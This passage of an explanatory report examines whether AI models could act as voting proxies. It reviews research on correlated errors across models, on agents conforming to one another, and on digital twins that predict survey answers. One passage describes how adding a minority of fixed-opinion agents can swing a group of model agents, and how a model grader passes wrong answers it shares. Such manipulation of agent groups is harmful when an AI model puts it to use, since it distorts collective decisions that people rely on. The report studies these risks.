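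Thresholds can magnify even smaller errors. German parties normally need 5% of the list vote to win list seats in parliament. In February 2025 the party BSW got 4.981% and fell 9,529 votes short, according to the *Zweite Beschlussempfehlung des Wahlprüfungsausschusses* (2025), a report by the Bundestag committee that reviews election complaints. BSW blamed counting errors, including confusion with Bündnis Deutschland, a similarly named party next to it on most ballot papers. It believed it should have had 35 seats, which would have left the governing coalition without a majority. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the Constitutional Court rejected the complaint as inadmissible because the party had not described a sufficiently concrete error that would have affected seats. Nobody has shown that miscounting kept BSW out, but misrecording the votes of 0.4% of a party's supporters would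 produce a gap of that size.

Random errors can favor one candidate if different candidates' supporters fill in their ballots differently. Blom, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral*, added random misreadings of digits to the published ballots from Australian Senate elections. Voters there can rank either parties or, in a longer list, individual candidates. The longer lists contain more digits to misread and face stricter validity rules, so random errors invalidate them more often.

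In Tasmania in 2016, the last seat went to Nick McKim, who relied more on the longer lists than his rival Kate McCulloch did. In simulations, McCulloch never won the seat when there were no digit errors, but she won it consistently at an error rate of 1% per digit, with the switch at around 0.5%. Most estimates of the real error rate were below that, and none of the other 15 simulated contests changed at rates up to 1%. Applying the same validity rule to both kinds of ballot mostly removed the bias. A proxy that fills in a long ranking may create a similar problem if its occasional errors hurt some candidates more than others.

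### One direction or a different one each time

Over many votes, the effect of a model's bias depends on whether it always points the same way. A constant bias might favor No, or one political camp, on every question, whereas a question-specific bias might favor Yes on housing and No on pensions. There is some evidence for each. The models that Fulay and colleagues tested leaned liberal by default on contested policies, while *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) reports strong biases that vary randomly from topic to topic.

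Swiss referendums give a realistic spread of margins for comparing the two. Between February 2020 and February 2025, Switzerland held 49 national votes, and in ten of them the Yes share was within three points of 50%. Five of those ten had a Yes majority and five had a No majority. For example, the Swissvotes database lists Yes shares of 47.30% for expanding the motorways and 48.42% for new subletting rules, both in November 2024.

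Suppose everyone had voted through proxies with a net directional error of three points. A constant bias towards No would have reversed the five narrow Yes majorities and left the other results unchanged. (One of those five measures failed anyway, because it also needed a majority of the cantons.) If the direction had instead been random for each vote, each of the ten close votes would have had a 50% chance of being reversed, so the expected number of reversals is also five.

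At the same rate, either kind of bias would reverse about ten of a hundred decisions. If the bias is constant, all ten reversals would favor the same side, and people who often vote Yes would keep losing votes they would otherwise have won. Random bias would split the reversals about evenly between the two sides, but the law would still differ from what voters wanted in about ten places.

A question-specific bias is harder to find than a constant one. Over a hundred questions, a constant three-point error still averages three points, but an error of the same size that changes direction at random typically averages about 0.3 points. An auditor who looked only at the average could therefore conclude that the model was nearly neutral. Auditors can also measure a constant error on past votes and subtract it from later ones, but for a question-specific error they need a fresh audit sample for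 each question. Repeating the vote with the same wording and model would not expose either kind of error.

Error rates may also fall over time as proxies learn. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) simulates a long series of votes in which learning delegates stand in for absent voters. With more rounds, the delegates had more training data and the outcomes came closer to the outcomes without delegates, while the number of voters made little difference. But the random noise in these voters' preferences centers on zero, so it doesn't push everyone in one direction as a shared default would. Also, a proxy that always votes in its user's place gets no new votes from that user to learn from.

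### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy depends on the total number of wrong votes, but wrong votes in opposite directions cancel out in the election result. If 7% of votes are wrong, the net error could be anything from zero to seven points. In a two-way vote, accuracy alone can guarantee the right winner only if the share of wrong votes is smaller than the rightful winner's margin above 50%. If every voter delegates, that requires more than 98% accuracy when A has 52% support, and more than 99.6% for a vote as close as the Swiss one on electronic identity.

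In the predictions that Qi and colleagues collected, accuracy on individual votes was only loosely related to accuracy on the total. For the 2016 presidential election, Claude matched 83.2% of respondents' reported votes, and its total was off by 0.1 points. For 2020 it matched 84.7%, but its total was off by 3.1 points. The total from the other model, a small version of Llama, was off by 8.3 points for 2012. With a prompt that separated individual political signals from the representation of racial groups, Llama's accuracy on individual votes fell from 78.6% to 75.7%, but the error in its total fell to 1.9 points.

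Claude's total for 2016 was nearly perfect because two large errors canceled out. It put the Democratic share 9.4 points too low among men and 8.6 points too high among women. A proxy service that checked only its overall total would have missed both errors. In 2020 the error was 10.6 points for men and only 3.5 for women, so much less of it canceled. The profiles contained just six facts about each person, such as age, education and ideology, and proxies with a fuller record of their users may do better.

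Errors about a small group can go unnoticed in the overall total even when no opposite error cancels them. Both models overestimated the 2020 Democratic share among Native American respondents by more than 13 points. Only 89 of the 5,141 respondents were Native American, so the estimate is imprecise, and an error of that size moves the overall total by less than a quarter of a point.

Correlated errors can misrepresent much of a minority group even in a vote that isn't close. Suppose 60% of voters want a new road, and a rural group that makes up 8% of the electorate is 90% against it. The AI proxies record half of the group's opponents as supporters and make no other mistakes. The road passes with 63.6% instead of 60%, and 96.4% of all votes are recorded correctly. Within the rural group, however, 45% of people have a vote recorded against their wishes, so the group appears to support the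 road by 55% to 45%. Under a proportional voting rule, the same errors could also reduce the group's share of seats or funding.

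## Experiments: how often different models make the same mistake

The examples above mostly used invented error rates and correlations. Several teams have measured how often real models err together, mostly on questions with a known answer, where errors are easy to count. Their measures differ, so a 0.6 in one study doesn't mean the same thing as a 0.6 in another.

### The same wrong answer

The largest comparison is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same answer when both were wrong.

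Every question on Helm has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrong would match a third of the time if they chose at random. When both were wrong, the models tested matched 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

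Chance is a weak baseline, though, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to include a tempting wrong answer, and human test-takers choose it too. Kim and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, so we can't tell from the 60% how much of the agreement is peculiar to models.

In the same study, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fit 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated some of the résumé-job pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. These errors correlated at about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. That number partly reflects the researchers' own judgment, because if they were generous to one résumé, every model would appear to underrate it.

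They then simulated a job market in which each employer let a randomly chosen model rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When the models ranked them, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, but applying to an employer with a different model helped them much less than it would have if the models had judged independently.

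Shared errors also make it harder for one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade other models' answers, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions to test whether a vote among models helps. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the right answer was often outvoted.

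In the study by Manrique and colleagues, the majority vote of 15 models beat 11 of them. The models averaged about 75% accuracy, and the vote removed almost two-fifths of the average model's errors. The study concludes that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But for an electorate whose members use many different models, the average is the fairer comparison.

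Some of the shared errors came from problems with the questions. Of the ten hardest, two asked about a government resolution that the models hadn't been given, one depended on a court ruling issued after their training, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A mistake in the answer key also creates shared errors, because two models that both give the right answer then count as having made the same error.

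### Asking again, or asking another model

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The useful measure is whether they are wrong on the same questions. Li and Hai measured this by having 28 models approve or reject 1,557 items whose status was known. The items were 400 factual claims with evidence, 400 worked solutions to math problems, 357 short programs, and 400 answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. Each model judged every item four times, once at its most predictable setting and three times with some randomness, for a total of 174,384 votes.

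Asking the same model three times and taking the majority answer hardly reduced the error. The latent correlation between a model's repeated answers had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Similarly, in the election predictions that Qi and colleagues collected, Claude gave the same answer each time for more than 99% of respondents.

Asking a model from another family helped more. Among the 20 models with downloadable weights, pairs from different families had latent correlations of about 0.6. At that correlation, a group of voters who are each right 80% of the time is worth fewer than three independent voters, however large the group is.

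The real committees also gained little from size. Li and Hai measured a committee's error as the share of good items it rejected plus the share of bad items it approved. For the factual claims, this sum fell from 0.245 to 0.194 when the committee grew from 3 to 25 randomly chosen models. For the math solutions, it rose from 0.895 to 0.921, probably because many of the smaller models were close to guessing on that task.

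The figure of 0.6 excludes models that approved or rejected nearly everything, because the method can't estimate a correlation from such lopsided votes. This omission matters for proxies, since a proxy with a strong default position would also approve or reject nearly everything.

Reasoning step by step before voting made some models less correlated. When the same pairs from a group of 11 models with downloadable weights were compared with and without reasoning, the latent correlation on bad items was lower with reasoning by 0.19 for factual claims and 0.11 for misconceptions. The changes for math and code were too uncertain to support a conclusion. In the same test of eight leading commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the average correlation on misconceptions was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.76 with it, although the test could have missed a drop of 0.2.

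### Forecasts, and a lean towards "yes"

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all old models by now, to give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A model that gave 70% to something that never happened had an error of +0.7.

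The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The models may have learned some outcomes from their training data, so Spiro also calculated the average without the questions on which all three were very confident and right. It was 0.78.

Part of this correlation arises because the forecasts are scored against the same outcomes. If two forecasters say 50% to everything, both are off by +0.5 whenever an event doesn't happen and by −0.5 whenever it does, so their errors correlate perfectly even though they share no misconception. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the human figures come from other research that used different questions.

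The models also erred in the same direction, which matters more for voting. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. If proxies had a similar lean when they filled in ballots, switching companies would reduce the lean but not remove it.

To test whether people had picked up the models' errors, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' later answers, but they also moved towards the truth, and after adjusting for that, Spiro detected no influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so the result is weak evidence either way. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled. At the time, the crowd's average squared error was about half that of the best of the three models,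 so forecasters had little reason to copy them.

Bots have since improved a great deal. In Metaculus's results for summer 2026, a team of bots nearly matched a team of professional forecasters. A group can therefore be highly accurate even when its members share errors. Shared errors limit how much the group improves on its members, but if the members are very good, there is little error left to remove. At a latent correlation of 0.6, the error rate of a majority vote with infinitely many voters falls from 14% to less than 2% as each voter's accuracy rises from 80% to 95%.

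### When no answer is correct

Many ballot questions are about preferences, so it would help to know how similar models' answers are when there is no right or wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations and had each model answer each request 50 times. They scored the similarity of answers with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts score 1.

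Answers from different models to the same request had average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two models from the Chinese developer Qwen produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a self-help page. Most of the models called time a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request will look alike because they share a topic, length and tone. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, still had similarity scores of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence, compared with about 61% of pairs in the original data.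 The difference still indicates some convergence, but much less than a comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

It is also unclear whether people would be more original. The river appeared in 90% of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined and in 80% of those they collected from 15 newer models, but it is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. They tried to gather human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. However, Kim and colleagues describe a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

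A model that always compares time to a river might still represent both sides of a rent-control vote well. Fulay and colleagues measured more relevant defaults and found that four models leaned the same way on contested policies.

### Why separately built models agree

Researchers usually suggest three causes for these shared mistakes. Developers train their models on much the same internet text. They then use similar post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to give the kind of answer people rate highly. Some models also learn from text that other models wrote. None of the studies here trained models that differed in only one of these respects, so the evidence for each cause is indirect.

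Kim and colleagues come closest, with a statistical analysis of which pairs of models share the most errors:

| What the two models have in common | Change in agreement when both err, Hugging Face | Change in agreement when both err, Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both well above average in accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

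("Well above average" means one standard deviation. Each row holds the other characteristics constant.)

On Helm, being accurate made two models more alike than coming from the same company did. Li and Hai found no clear effect of family. In their raw data, models from the same family were less correlated than models from different ones (0.48 against 0.60), but the difference was no longer clear once they allowed for ability and task. On the Colombian law questions, Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is from the same family. This is partly because Manrique and colleagues also counted shared right answers as agreement, and two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions.

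At least two things could explain why accurate models share more of their remaining errors. The models may have learned nearly everything in the same body of text and so have the same gaps. Or improvement may remove the ordinary mistakes first, leaving questions with misleading wording or a wrong answer key, on which any good model would be marked wrong. The analysis can't separate these explanations, which matters because the first would be a worry for proxies, while the second would mostly reflect flaws in the tests.

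Spiro offers a hint that shared training text may contribute to the models' shared errors. Before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters were too high or too low on much the same topics as the models later were (a correlation of 0.87), so the models may have learned these biases from people. But the comparison rests on only five topics, and the match disappeared in the questions that resolved later.

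Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and others, who found that the code a model writes varies less than the code it learned from, and that training on human feedback reduces that variation further. So post-training can narrow the range of a model's answers, but this doesn't establish whether it moves different companies' models towards the same answers.

The most suggestive case of copying is a pair of models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of all questions, and on those questions they chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A connection seems very likely, but it is unknown whether one model learned from the other's output or both derive from the same earlier model. Jiang and colleagues also suspect that models learn from each other's text, but did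 not test this.

A voter who wants a second opinion from another AI model can easily find out which company made it, but this is a poor guide to whether it will make the same mistakes as the first.

### When agents see one another's choices

In all of these experiments, the models answered separately. Proxies that debate before voting, or that can see a running tally, might also influence each other, which would produce agreement even between models that had nothing in common at the start.

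In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly assigned one of two meaningless options to each of 50 agents, all running on the same model. Then they repeatedly picked one agent, showed it a list of what all the others currently supported, and asked it to choose again. They did not instruct the agents to agree with one another. Groups using GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus became unanimous in every run, while those using GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

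Let m be the share of agents supporting option A minus the share supporting B. For nine of the ten models tested, the probability that an agent chose A was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is what the researchers call the majority force. Physicists use the same formula for magnets. Suppose 60% of the agents support A, so m is 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent chooses A with a probability of about 60%, and the majority has no tendency to grow. If β is 2, the probability is 69%. As more agents choose, the majority grows, which makes A more attractive still, until about 98% of the group supports it.

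Real opinions are not meaningless options, and models lean towards some of them. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and added a term h for the model's own lean:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

With β = 2 and a slight lean towards A (h = 0.1), an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 60% of the time, and the group drifts towards A. But if 80% of the group starts out supporting B, an agent chooses A only 12% of the time, so the group stays with B even though every member leans towards A. A much stronger lean (h = 0.5) is enough to move the group to A.

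The researchers found both patterns. When groups of 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 started evenly divided, they always came to favor gender self-identification over classification by biological sex. When 45 of the 50 started in favor of classification by biological sex, almost every run ended with the group favoring it. Gemma's agents chose renewable energy over fossil fuels regardless of the starting split. A group can get stuck on the side its model is biased against in more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma, 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

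An outsider could exploit this by adding agents that never change their position. In the Gemma example, 35 such agents turned the group of 50 against self-identification, and the group kept that position after the 35 were removed. De Marzo and colleagues write of "small numbers" of adversarial agents, but here they made up 41% of all agents.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, removed the list of everyone's opinions. In the game, two agents at a time choose between two words. Each gains 100 points if they match and loses 50 if they don't, and each remembers its last five rounds. The researchers measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, which let them simulate very large groups with little computation.

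A single GPT-4o agent had no preference between the words "White" and "African". Groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of a hundred 98%, and groups of a thousand every time. Chance decides the outcome in a small group, but in a large one the outcome is decided by a tendency that wasn't visible in the individual agent. Groups sometimes reversed the individual agent's preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent favored "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Given "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT and Llama agents settled on "his".

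These results seem to conflict with those of De Marzo and colleagues on group size. In their first study, the majority force weakened as groups grew, and beyond some size a group could not realistically become unanimous. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In the experiments by Flint and colleagues, larger groups almost always reached agreement, and did so more predictably. The results probably differ because De Marzo and colleagues showed each agent a list that grew with the group, while Flint and colleagues showed it a single partner, however large the group was.

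Models also conform to a group on questions that have a right answer. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), models compared the lengths of lines. They were always right when they answered alone, but began to give the wrong answer after reading that other participants had chosen it. They did so more often when those participants were described as "scientists" than as "kids".

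None of the agents in these experiments represented anybody. A proxy's file on its user might bias each agent differently and keep the group from agreeing. Giordano De Marzo told Dolan that the first study deliberately had no memory, stakes or correct answer, and that adding goals should make agreement easier. For proxies, that would depend on the goal, since an instruction to stick to the user's view makes agreement harder. Proxies that vote secretly and simultaneously avoid the problem because they can't follow each other's votes.

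### From wrong answers to misread voters

A benchmark question has the same correct answer for every model, but the correct vote on a ballot depends on the voter. If 52% of voters want a measure and every proxy votes yes, the proxies agree perfectly, but only 52% of them are right, and all the errors fall on the measure's opponents. On a benchmark, perfect agreement would make them all right or all wrong together. A correlation from a benchmark therefore can't be used directly in a formula for election results. The election result depends on the net directional error, which is 48 points towards yes in this example, and none of these studies measured that error for real voters.

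The near-perfect correlation of a model with itself probably overstates the problem too. Li and Hai gave each model exactly the same text several times, whereas two users of one model give it different files. If the files are detailed, the differences between them can lead the model to different answers, and it may make different mistakes. If the files are nearly empty, the model receives almost the same text for both users, which is much closer to Li and Hai's experiment.

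Benchmarks could also be too reassuring because companies compete to get factual questions right, and errors on those questions shrink from year to year. No public leaderboard measures how well models predict what farmers in one county think of a swimming pool. A model can improve at law and forecasting while remaining just as wrong about those farmers, and so can its competitors if they all learned about farmers from the same sources.

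In the election predictions by Qi and colleagues, Claude and Llama made the same large error about Native American respondents, even though the models come from different companies and differ greatly in ability. This is weak evidence that different models make the same mistakes, because the group was so small that the match could be a coincidence. A proper test needs many people whose real answers are known, and several models that predict those answers from the same information.

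## Survey simulations: how well models answer for a particular person

Survey researchers have been running similar tests. Polls are slow and expensive, so researchers and market-research firms want to know whether a model could answer in a person's place. They give the model some facts about a real respondent, ask it a question the respondent has already answered, and compare the two answers. An AI proxy would also use facts about a person to answer a ballot question, usually without the person's real answer to check against.

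### From a few facts to a digital twin

The simplest method is a demographic prompt. The researcher tells the model to answer as a particular person, such as a 60-year-old Catholic nurse from Ohio who votes Republican, and repeats this with other descriptions to build a simulated poll. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues showed that such prompts could reproduce patterns of attitudes found in American election surveys. That year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that models reflected some groups' opinions better than others', and that describing a group in the prompt did little to fix this. In 2024 James Bisbee and colleagues got averages close to those of real surveys, but their simulated people were too much alike, and the answers changed with the wording of the prompt and when the test was run.

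A digital twin draws on a much longer record of one real person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on current issues. The participants also filled in surveys and answered the test questions again two weeks later. The researchers then gave a model each person's demographics, a short self-description, the survey answers, the interview, or both the survey answers and the interview. The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a current model.

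In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions, most of them from personality and reasoning tests. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used existing data from a German household survey that has run since 1984. Their fullest record held 766 answers per person, and they tested the twins of 500 people on 183 other questions.

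In all three studies, the main twins received the record in the prompt, without retraining. The Stanford voting agents received their preferences files the same way.

### Why some twins look good and others poor

When prompted with both the interviews and the surveys, the twins in the study by Park and colleagues gave the same answer as their human counterparts to 72.8% of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Participants repeated their own first answers 79.5% of the time, so the twins matched them about 92% as often as they matched themselves. The researchers trained another model on other participants' records and answers to the test questions, and its twins matched 75.2% of answers.

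Peng and colleagues got much weaker results. On a typical outcome, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Accuracy was 0.748 with the full record and 0.746 with demographics alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random answers scored 0.629.

These two accuracy figures measure different things. Park and colleagues counted exact matches, while Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for coming close:

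accuracy = 1 − (average distance between twin and person) / (length of the scale)

A twin that answers 6 for someone who answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. This is why random answers do so well, and why figures near 0.75 are less impressive than they sound. The useful comparison is with what a model scores when it knows nothing about the person:

| Study and measure | Random answers | No personal information | Demographics only | Fullest record |
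|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, exact match | 35% | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| Peng and colleagues, closeness | 62.9% | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann, mixture of both | not given | 65–66% | 70.6% | 76.2% |

(For the first study, "no personal information" means always giving the sample's most common answer. The last row is for one model, Qwen 3, answering without step-by-step reasoning.)

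A yes-or-no vote is either right or wrong, so exact matches are closer to what a ballot requires. Peng and colleagues give the example of two similar people who answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins given only their demographics might both answer 3, while twins given the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one, so accuracy is the same, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. If the question were a ballot measure and everyone at 4 or above voted yes, only the second pair would get both votes right. If everyone at 3 or above voted yes, the second pair would record two yes votes where there should be one, because both twins' answers are too high.

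Dividing a twin's accuracy by people's own consistency makes the results of Park and colleagues look even better. Some adjustment is reasonable because people change their answers, but always guessing the most common answer already scores 75% on this measure, without any information about the individual. A twin could also match people's answers more often than the 79.5% of the time that they match their own. Suppose people give their settled answer to a yes-or-no question 88% of the time. They would agree with themselves about 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), but a twin that always gave the settled answer would match them 88% of the time.

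Researchers also calculate correlations in two ways, either across one person's answers to different questions or across different people's answers to the same question. An earlier version of the study by Park and colleagues reported correlations much higher than 0.2, but Peng and colleagues point out that it used the first method. Most people like clean water more than higher taxes, so a twin that reproduces only this shared preference will do fairly well by that measure. On a ballot, everyone answers the same question, so the twin has to distinguish the people who will vote yes from those who will vote no.

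*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports both kinds of correlation for tasks from research on human judgment. The correlations were medium to large across each person's answers but mostly below 0.3 across people on the same question, where they were no better than chance for about half of the tasks.

The remaining differences probably come from the questions. Peng and colleagues asked about new topics that had little to do with the personality tests in the record. Kinzinger and Hartmann picked their test questions at random from the same survey that supplied the record, so a twin might predict one answer about housing after reading many others on the same topic. Their correlations reached 0.59, and the full record added about 11 points of accuracy, compared with 1.4 points for Peng and colleagues. But only about seven of Kinzinger and Hartmann's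 183 test questions were about attitudes, values or personality, so their results may not apply to politics.

The relevance of the information about a person seems to matter more than the amount. When Zhang and Ma predicted answers to personality questions, a selection of closely related answers worked nearly as well as everything known about the person. Three answers about housing would probably help a proxy predict someone's vote on rent control more than three hundred answers about personality.

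A newer model alone does not seem to be enough to answer accurately for a particular person. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but their best correlation (0.23) came from the older GPT-4.1. They found lower correlations for political questions than for most other kinds. The General Social Survey is closer to a ballot than either of the other tests. A rich record clearly helped there, but even the specially trained model's twins gave a different answer from the person about a quarter of the time.

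### The typical answer instead of the person's own

A model given a person's age, country and values can infer how a typical person fitting that description would answer. But real people who fit the same description disagree, and simulations tend not to reproduce this disagreement.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how much is lost. They gave two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, 31 facts about each of 14,000 real Europeans: the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances, and 21 statements about their values, such as how much they cared for nature. The models then answered 15 questions on subjects such as immigration, trust and climate change.

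The 31 facts accounted for 19% of the variation in people's answers. The same facts accounted for two to three times as much variation in the models' answers, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. For example, a single line about equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers on reducing income differences. In people's answers, that line accounted for 14% of the predictable variation, less than their country did.

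About 81% of the variation in people's answers was unrelated to the 31 facts. The models reproduced only a small part of this, equal to 25% of the human variation for Gemini and 15% for GPT-5-mini. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question repeatedly didn't restore the missing variation, because its answers varied too little between runs.

The models also combined opinions in fewer ways. The researchers estimated that the 15 answers varied along nearly ten independent dimensions for people but only about five for the models. A person who wants both more immigration and more obedient children is therefore likely to get a twin with a more conventional set of views.

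This flattening can change the result of a vote even if the model doesn't favor either side. Suppose an electorate has three equal groups, and 55% of the first, 55% of the second and 30% of the third support a measure. Overall support is 46.7%, so the measure should fail. If each proxy is given only its user's group and votes with that group's majority, all the proxies for the first two groups vote yes and all those for the third vote no. The measure passes with 66.7%, a net directional error of 20 points.

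If a proxy's only information about its user is the user's group, voting with the group's majority gives it the best chance of being right about that user. In this example it is right 60% of the time. If the proxies instead voted yes at random for 55% or 30% of their users, depending on the group, they would get the total right but match only 53% of individuals. A developer who trains proxies only to be right about individuals would therefore make the total less accurate. More information about each user avoids this trade-off, because it splits the electorate into smaller groups whose members agree more.

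The models in the study by Suchecki and Florès did not make full use of the facts they were given. Their answers correlated with the real person's at 0.28 and 0.26, while a simple statistical formula using the same 31 facts reached about 0.44. The formula had the advantage, though, of learning from other people's answers to the same questions. The prompt also asked the models to play a "consumer", an odd role for political questions, and left out party and ideology, which a voting proxy would probably know.

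A simulation can match a population's overall opinions without matching those of its individual members. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compares simulated answers with data from the European Social Survey. The simulations predicted almost nothing about individuals' attitudes in any country, and they did no better in countries where they got the overall pattern of opinion right.

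### A lean that changes with the question

*Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, which gave this problem its name, divided respondents in five countries into several hundred groups by age, sex, education and other characteristics. It reports that on each topic the models gave similar answers for all groups, and that these answers were far from the real ones. For one model, the typical difference in happiness between two groups was only 29% of the real difference.

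When a model gives nearly the same answer for everybody, it is hard to say whom it is biased against. If it predicts "quite happy" for nearly everybody, it misrepresents unhappy people. On the next question, its answer may fit those people well and misrepresent others.

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, repeated the study and added newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. The models' median accuracy for a group was 0.83 (again with credit for coming close), but simply giving every group the survey average would have scored between 0.85 and 0.92. The researchers also checked whether the groups that resembled each other in the survey did so in the simulation. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median was 0.06. In a few cases the models exaggerated the differences between groups, but they nearly always put those differences in the wrong places. Getting a model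 to vary its answers more would therefore not be enough.

However, the lean isn't entirely random. Suchecki and Florès found that the average simulated answer was 0.44 standard deviations from the average human answer for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini, and that the two models erred in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions. Both models portrayed people as more interested in politics, more supportive of redistribution, more willing to admit immigrants of another ethnic group and less religious than they were. About 20% of the real respondents said they were not at all interested in politics, compared with 0.1% of the simulated ones.

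Errors of this size would outweigh most election margins. If opinions follow a bell curve and the public is evenly split, moving everyone 0.44 standard deviations in the same direction puts 67% of people on one side. Half that shift would still put 59% on that side.

Park and colleagues found that, compared with demographics alone, interviews and surveys together cut the twins' average bias by 50%, the missing variation by 57%, and the exaggerated link between people's opinions and their ideology by 60%. But the added data didn't make the twins' choices in games with real money any more accurate, even though participants chose fairly consistently in those games.

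Models from different companies share some of the same lean. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models answer 60 poll questions as random people from 12 countries. Averaged together, the six models' estimates of the share of people choosing an answer were typically off by about 20 percentage points. About 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six, and nearly two-thirds of that common part was the same in every country.

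### Post-training and human-like answers

Post-training, one suspected cause of models' shared mistakes, also makes them worse at predicting people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability various models gave to the participants' actual responses. In almost every comparison, a model trained only to predict text did better than its post-trained version, the kind people use as a chatbot.

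The average loss was small, at 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect. But the loss was larger in newer models, rising from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.16 for Qwen3.5. The researchers ruled out the simplest explanation, that post-trained models just answer more predictably than people do.

They also found that adding facts such as age, nationality and questionnaire scores hardly improved predictions for individuals. This doesn't contradict the gains that Park and colleagues got from interviews, which contain much more about a person's opinions. Most of the experiments tested things like reasoning or memory for words, so they don't show whether post-training moves political answers in one direction.

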